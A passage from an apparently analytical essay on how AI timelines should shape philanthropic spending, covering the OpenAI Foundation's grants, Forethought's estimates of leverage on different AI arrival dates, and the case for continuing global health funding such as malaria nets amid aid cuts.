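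Manheim thought the funder could move faster by giving through existing organisations, such as GiveWell, GiveDirectly and Coefficient, while it hired its own staff. With ten times as much money, GiveWell could accept a higher cost per life saved, perhaps $6,000 instead of $5,000, and support many more projects. But at the η of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell's programmes, that increase would allow only about 63% more spending. Spending ten times as much would raise the cost of the last life saved to nearly $12,000. Most donors would still consider that a very good result, but it shows that existing organisations have limited room for more funding at the original cost. Since Manheim wrote, Coefficient's $1 billion has used up much of that room at GiveWell.

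AI safety has even less spare capacity. A post on The Counterfactual argues that expanding the existing fellowships and research groups won't be enough to use the coming money. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* recommends starting many organisations in the hope that a handful will each grow large enough to absorb at least $1 billion over their lifetimes. It expects a shortage of talented people at every stage, including founders and the managers who would oversee each field. Those people take time to find, so limited capacity is a good reason to give less than $14 billion this year, but a weaker reason not to publish a schedule for reaching that amount.

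The foundation doesn't seem to have answered Manheim directly, but it has sped up.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's and other diseases | $100 million |
| May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| June 2026 | AI resilience (grants still being finalised) | Over $130 million |
| October 2026 | 163 community non-profits in the United States | $50 million |

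The May figure comes from *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), and the October one from *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026). In early December, the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026) put the total at $1 billion in commitments approved over eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid. The foundation thus approved its first billion ahead of schedule, though the sum is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025.

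Faster giving isn't always a response to short timelines. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, argues in *Resilience in the age of AI* that societies had decades to make electricity safe but will have only years for AI. His programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Grants in these areas may produce results quickly. Research into the causes of Alzheimer's may take much longer, although the foundation also wants to test existing drugs against the disease.

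Manheim's argument also assumes that the foundation's leaders expect AGI within about five years. Häberli pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, clearly does, but that it is unclear whether the rest of the board does. Manheim also acknowledged that the foundation and the company had the same board. Directors responsible for both may hesitate to sell shares, and the foundation says little about how it will decide when to sell.

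### Would money do more good if AI comes early?

People who want AI safety funders to concentrate on short timelines often argue that advanced AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early and that fewer people are preparing for that. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question whether these points justify that focus. They separate two factors that a funder should multiply: how likely a scenario is, and how much good the funder could do if it happened, which they call leverage.

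They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work to stop AI systems from taking over, leverage is

(reduction in the chance of takeover) × (value of the future if there is no takeover)

The second factor matters because avoiding a takeover does less good if something else then ruins the future. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities, assuming for each one that the earlier dangers didn't happen, then multiplied them to get a rough chance of a near-best future.

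| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of almost everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection or compromise | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
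| All four | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, but 2035 still scores highest. Taylor and MacAskill disagree by a factor of about four on how good the future is likely to be, but a funder choosing between two dates needs only the ratio between their values. Taylor estimates that a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027, while MacAskill estimates 1.54 times.

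Both authors expect AI to improve more abruptly if it arrives early, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. If it arrives late, China is more likely to lead, and both put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% in that case. 2035 comes out ahead in their estimates because it avoids the worst of both problems.

If the dates were equally likely, a funder should therefore concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if it could reduce the risk of takeover by 29–54% more there than in the 2035 one. Taylor and MacAskill think researchers and policy experts who can start at once may well meet that test, but they doubt that funders can. If AI automates research by the end of 2027, there won't be time to train people or build organisations that can use tens of billions of dollars. There would be time by 2035, and funders might also be able to hire AI systems as researchers,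 which would be much easier to do on a large scale. They add that effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years of that growth would multiply its resources two- to sixfold.

Other work aims to improve a future without takeover, for example by preventing coups that use AI. Its leverage depends on the chance of avoiding takeover, which both authors think is higher on longer timelines. They tentatively suggest that people doing this work plan for dates such as 2045.

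These results can easily reverse depending on how likely a funder thinks each timeline is. A funder who thinks 2035 is one and a half times as likely as 2027 should concentrate on 2027 only if it could reduce the risk 1.9 to 2.3 times as much on that timeline. But the AI Futures Project's researchers now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027 if nobody slows it down. A funder who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 should concentrate on 2027 even if it could reduce the risk only about half as much on that timeline.

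A funder probably couldn't achieve even that now that 2027 is weeks away. It could expand existing organisations, but a new institute would barely have hired its staff by then. Forethought's rough research note, which made the argument, said that estimates made on a different day could have put the early date ahead. Its more durable point is that a high probability of early AI doesn't show that money can do much about it.

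### Planning for a wide range of dates

In his March essay for Forethought, Ord argues against choosing between short and long timelines. Because well-informed people still disagree so much, he thinks everyone should spread their probability over many years and plan for all of them. He illustrates this by dividing Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms. The forecast chance of transformative AI was 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

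Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for short timelines, because the world would be least ready if AI arrived early. He suggests giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. But he thinks people who already specialise in AI risk may be giving them too much attention and may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

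Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the best choice if it would otherwise have done at least 1.25 times as much good as a project that pays off immediately. A ten-year project would need to do about 1.8 times as much. When someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the book would probably arrive too late.

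Slow projects can clear these hurdles because they sometimes grow enormously. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and Ord estimates that its members have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone. MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, is a similar case. But people remember the successes, and many slow projects never grow. Ord also says, however, that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This favours quick work, sometimes more strongly than the risk of finishing too late does.

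If advanced AI arrives late, that would also change which grants are useful. By 2035 the leading AI companies could be different, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment could have transformed public opinion. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on today's companies and politicians. He also warns against predictions that could discredit the field if nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

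Ord asks funders to consider the whole portfolio of work, but admits he doesn't know what it contains. Coefficient, the largest AI safety funder, hasn't published how much of its AI money goes to its short-timelines team, so outsiders can't tell whether it gives short timelines too little weight or too much.

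## Is it a mistake to move money out of global health because of AI timelines?

Other critics fear the opposite mistake, that hopes and alarm about AI will draw money and people away from work that is saving lives now. In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities answered people who thought AI had made most other charitable work pointless. The two had often heard this view at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, from people who had begun to doubt their own projects. Some potential funders had also expressed doubts to them about the value of other causes.

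AI could weaken the case for global health in two ways. A bednet could do less good than it would in a world without transformative AI. Or it could do as much good as ever, while a dollar spent on AI safety does even more. Clatterbuck and her co-author discussed only the first possibility, and only in the extreme form where AI makes other work useless or nearly so.

### Would AI make health work pointless?

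One argument for moving money is that AI systems that do what people want will soon solve the problems charities work on. If AI is about to eradicate malaria, nobody needs to buy bednets. Clatterbuck and her co-author answer that even if AI eradicated malaria in five years, the lives saved in the meantime would still count. They also ask how AI would do it, since a lack of intelligence is often not the main obstacle. Someone still has to manufacture a new drug, get it approved, pay for it and deliver it. Very effective HIV treatments already exist, for example, but political changes in the United States took away money and infrastructure that brought them to patients.

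This answer is weaker for malaria than for farm animals. Meat companies will also use AI to make factory farming more profitable, whereas no industry has an interest in making malaria harder to cure. Physical obstacles may also matter less than the original article suggested. When a commenter argued that investors could build many cultured-meat plants at once, Clatterbuck agreed that construction wasn't a significant bottleneck and put more weight on laws and public attitudes. The case for continuing to fund malaria work therefore depends mostly on how long politics, funding and delivery would take.

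Another argument is that AI may kill everyone, so only preventing that matters. Clatterbuck's article compares this with nuclear war, which could also make most other work irrelevant, though few people see it as a reason to stop all other charity. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, health work keeps its value in the other 90% of cases. Bednets would still be useful even if extinction were nearly certain. A comment on ScienceMon's post suggests that for someone who puts the risk above 99%, charities that help people now look pretty good, because there is almost no long-term future to protect. A high risk of extinction is a reason to fund AI safety only if grants can reduce that risk.

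Others argue that AI will change the world so unpredictably that funders should save their money and make new plans afterwards. According to the article, however, if a funder has no idea whether AI will help or hinder its plans, the possibilities cancel out and the current plan is still the best guess. A field that stops work also loses its experts. Coefficient Giving is responding to the prospect of transformative AI by spending its health money sooner rather than saving it.

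All three arguments could also count against much AI work. If AI can solve malaria, perhaps it can also solve AI safety, and if nobody can predict the world after transformative AI, today's AI policies may become as obsolete as today's health programmes. This reply works well against the advice to wait, but less well against the hope that AI will solve everything, because that hope depends on AI systems doing what people want, which is what safety research tries to achieve.

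The article also warns against treating transformative AI as a single event that ends in either utopia or extinction. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter. One failed forecast about nuclear weapons is little evidence about AI, but it shows that a list of dramatic outcomes can leave out the one that occurs.

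### Undercut or outweighed?

Some readers thought this defence missed the main reason to prefer AI work. One wrote that AI is such a big deal that making it go better matters far more, whether or not other projects keep their value. Clatterbuck accepted that her question wouldn't matter if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but she doubted that this was generally true. She gave examples of work that AI could make more valuable, such as making it harder to buy ingredients for biological weapons, which would matter more if AI gave attackers the knowledge they now lack.

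Those examples don't strengthen the case for bednets, so the objection still applies. A funder who believes the next dollar does more good in AI safety should move it there even if every net works as planned. But that belief depends on the funder's views about how much future generations matter and how much a grant can reduce the risk. Short timelines don't settle either question, and a grant may achieve little if AI arrives before anyone can spend the money well. Even Dalva, who expects other causes to do more good, could imagine giving GiveWell large sums that would be hard to use well elsewhere.

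Another reader suggested the more moderate claim that AI might remove 50–90% of the expected value of other work, which could still justify moving a lot of money. Clatterbuck agreed that AI could substantially reduce the value of many projects, but didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI could also make some problems worse or raise the stakes of present decisions. That is a good reason not to apply one percentage to everything, but it doesn't show that the loss is small for any particular programme.

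The allocation formula shows why the difference between programmes matters. Suppose a funder splits its money equally among AI safety, fast health programmes such as bednets and slow ones such as deworming, and that this split is ideal at η = 1 before the funder considers how AI might undercut its health work.

| Value that AI removes | AI safety | Fast health | Slow health | All health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
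| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 70% from slow health only | 43% | 43% | 13% | 57% |
| 70% from all health | 63% | 19% | 19% | 38% |

If AI undercuts only the slow programmes, bednets should get more money than before. A funder who applied the 70% loss to all health work would instead cut bednet funding almost in half.

According to another comment, people should ask not only whether AI makes their current work useless but also whether they could now do much more good elsewhere, and it would be surprising if short timelines left the list of best causes unchanged. Clatterbuck acknowledged that the article had no detailed analysis of which causes would matter most if timelines are short.

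### Benefits that arrive before AI does

Short AI timelines barely weaken the case for funding bednets. A net lasts about three years, and less in some places. If transformative AI made every net worthless on the day it arrived, a net that starts protecting children today, and works equally well for three years, would lose half its expected value only if there were a 50% chance that such AI would arrive within about 16 months. But charities often pay for nets well in advance. If a net reaches a household two years after the grant, a 50% chance of such AI within about three and a half years of the grant would halve the net's expected value.

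Some forecasters expect AI to replace whole research teams that soon, but the calculation also assumes that nets become worthless at once. That would happen only if AI killed the children the nets protect, or if something better reached their villages almost immediately. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation wrote that AGI timelines didn't matter to their daily work of making net distributions more efficient and transparent.

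Other health grants also produce benefits quickly. Coefficient Giving has helped pay for a $6.3 million programme that gives infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic twice a year. In a large trial, mass treatment with the same drug reduced child deaths by roughly 14%. Another $10.2 million will help add iron to wheat flour in India, reaching about 30 million people a year at $0.17 each. Some of these people should soon have more energy because they will be less anaemic, although the benefits to children's development will take longer.

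Deworming and other programmes that aim mainly to raise later incomes lack this protection, as *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* points out. In the discussion of *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, one participant found such slow programmes less exciting but still thought causes such as global health were worthwhile.

### The need for health money since 2025

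Cuts in foreign aid have left more for charities to fund. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in The Lancet Global Health, projected how many more people would die by 2030 if governments continued their recent cuts, and how many if they made much deeper ones. ISGlobal, the Barcelona research institute that ran the study, thinks the milder scenario is closer to what is happening. The American government had announced an end to 83% of its aid programmes, but the study's coordinator said in Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* that newer estimates put the actual reduction below 40%.

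Other estimates cover only the American cuts. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) based its estimates on the fall in spending up to the end of the fiscal year. *A deadly equation* (Pretorius, 2025) modelled tuberculosis in 26 countries.

| Source | What it covers | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* | Recent aid cuts continue, to 2030 | 9.4 million (6.2–12.6 million), including 2.5 million children under five |
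| The same study | Severe aid cuts, to 2030 | 22.6 million (16.3–29.3 million), including 5.4 million children under five |
| Kenny and Sandefur | American cuts, from the fall in money paid out | 0.5–1.0 million |
| Kenny and Sandefur | American cuts, from the fall in money committed | 0.67–1.6 million |
| Pretorius | American tuberculosis cuts, 2025–2030 | 0.1 million if services recover within three months, 2.2 million if they don't recover for years |

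All of these figures come from models. The Lancet study relies on a past association between aid and death rates in 93 countries, and it could overstate the deaths if governments or other donors replace some of the money. Some services have held up better than people feared. *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that countries supported by the Global Fund, which pays for work on those three diseases, had put over a million more people on HIV treatment and kept up tuberculosis treatment. The Global Fund itself seems more worried, as the title of its *Progress Against the World's Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) suggests.

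Malaria was getting worse before the 2025 cuts. According to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026), there were about 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before. The World Health Organization blames climate change, biological resistance and poor coverage as well as shrinking aid.

Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the charity could use another $4–5 billion over six years, or about $670–830 million a year. The charity raised $347 million in its 2026 financial year, including GiveWell's large grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At that grant's cost of about $4,100 per death prevented, the additional $4–5 billion would prevent 1.0–1.2 million deaths. The real number would probably be lower, because nets save fewer lives in places with less malaria.

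But greater need doesn't always make the next dollar much more valuable. If other donors cut a programme's funding by a third, the next dollar does 50% more good at η = 1, but only 16% more at the η of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell's programmes. GiveWell lowered its funding bar after the aid cuts because its own funding was growing so fast. The cuts are better evidence that health charities have room for much more money than that each extra dollar does much more good. The projected deaths would come by 2030, so preventing them doesn't depend on the world staying the same for decades.

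### How soon would AI help poor countries?

The hope that AI will soon solve global health problems also depends on how fast new technology spreads. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, slow clinical trials could hold back new drugs, so they ask how researchers and regulators could make testing faster. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

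Poor countries may face longer delays. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) applies three schools of development economics to the question and finds AI most promising against disease and the difficulties of farming in the tropics. But countries also need absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, institutions and infrastructure to put a new technology to use. Mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty and helped families cope with sudden losses, but the evidence that it made whole economies more productive is much weaker.

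Companies may also have little reason to use AI to develop treatments for diseases that mainly affect poor people. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. Even if AI makes drug discovery cheaper, charities may still have to fund the discovery of drugs that nobody can sell at a profit.

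The industrial revolution, the usual comparison for transformative AI, spread its benefits unevenly. Income per person in the tropics was about 70% of the level in temperate regions in 1820 and 25% in 1992. If AI follows that pattern, it could transform the world while hundreds of millions of people still need bednets.

In Devex's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, Peter Sands of the Global Fund says that AI may spread faster in poor countries because fewer people there will complain that it took their jobs. The Global Fund has invested about $170 million over four years in AI-based tuberculosis screening, partly in places that had no radiologists to replace. But Sands also notes that many clinics have no internet connection. *What does AI progress mean for health systems* adds that an improvement at one stage often increases demand at the next. For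 instance, clinics that find more tuberculosis patients will need more drugs and nurses.

Slow adoption is a good reason not to count on AI soon making health charities unnecessary, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the fear that AI will kill people, because a catastrophe could happen before rural clinics get internet access. Rethink Priorities deliberately left superintelligence out of its analysis.

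Slow adoption of AI in poor countries also protects income programmes less than it seems to. AI in rich countries could eliminate factory and call-centre jobs in poor countries long before it improves their clinics. A child treated for worms today could then grow up in a village that hardly uses AI and still find fewer good jobs.

### Has any major funder made this cut?

No major funder appears to have cut global health funding because of AI timelines. In September, Coefficient Giving told the health organisations it supports to expect more money in the years ahead. GiveWell expects to grant roughly $1 billion this year and is working towards giving several times that in future. According to Gavi (2026), GiveWell has also committed up to $214 million to malaria vaccines. The Gates Foundation still spends most of its budget on health.

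Open Philanthropy came closest to moving money out of global health because of AI timelines when, after its losses in 2022, it decided to reduce its support for GiveWell while planning to double its spending on catastrophic risks. Rapid progress in AI was one reason, but the fall in its assets and the collapse of the Future Fund mattered more.

Coefficient's health spending could also fall once this year's surge ends. A smaller health budget in 2028 would then partly reflect AI timelines, but it wouldn't show that Coefficient had come to value health less.

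Spending more on AI could reduce funding for other catastrophic risks before it reduces funding for health. One reader of Clatterbuck's article thought funders had maintained their support for poverty and animal charities while sharply cutting funding for existential risks other than AI. Clatterbuck replied that if a funder puts AI in the same budget as those other risks and keeps the total steady, any extra money for AI has to come from the money for the other risks. Coefficient has avoided this problem in biosecurity by increasing both its AI and biosecurity budgets.

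Critics have a better case that attention and careers are shifting towards AI, but their evidence is mostly what people have told them. GiveWell more than doubled its research team in about two years, so at least one large health funder can still hire. Coefficient is also trying to bring new people into work on what transformative AI means for global health. In the call for proposals, Mousa gives this priority over funding research projects that Coefficient has specified in advance.

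Losing people to AI work could still seriously harm global health. Coefficient Giving thinks a big question for the expected new money is whether there will be enough concrete plans and enough leaders ready to carry them out at scale. If many of those leaders work on AI instead, larger health budgets will do less good than funders expect.
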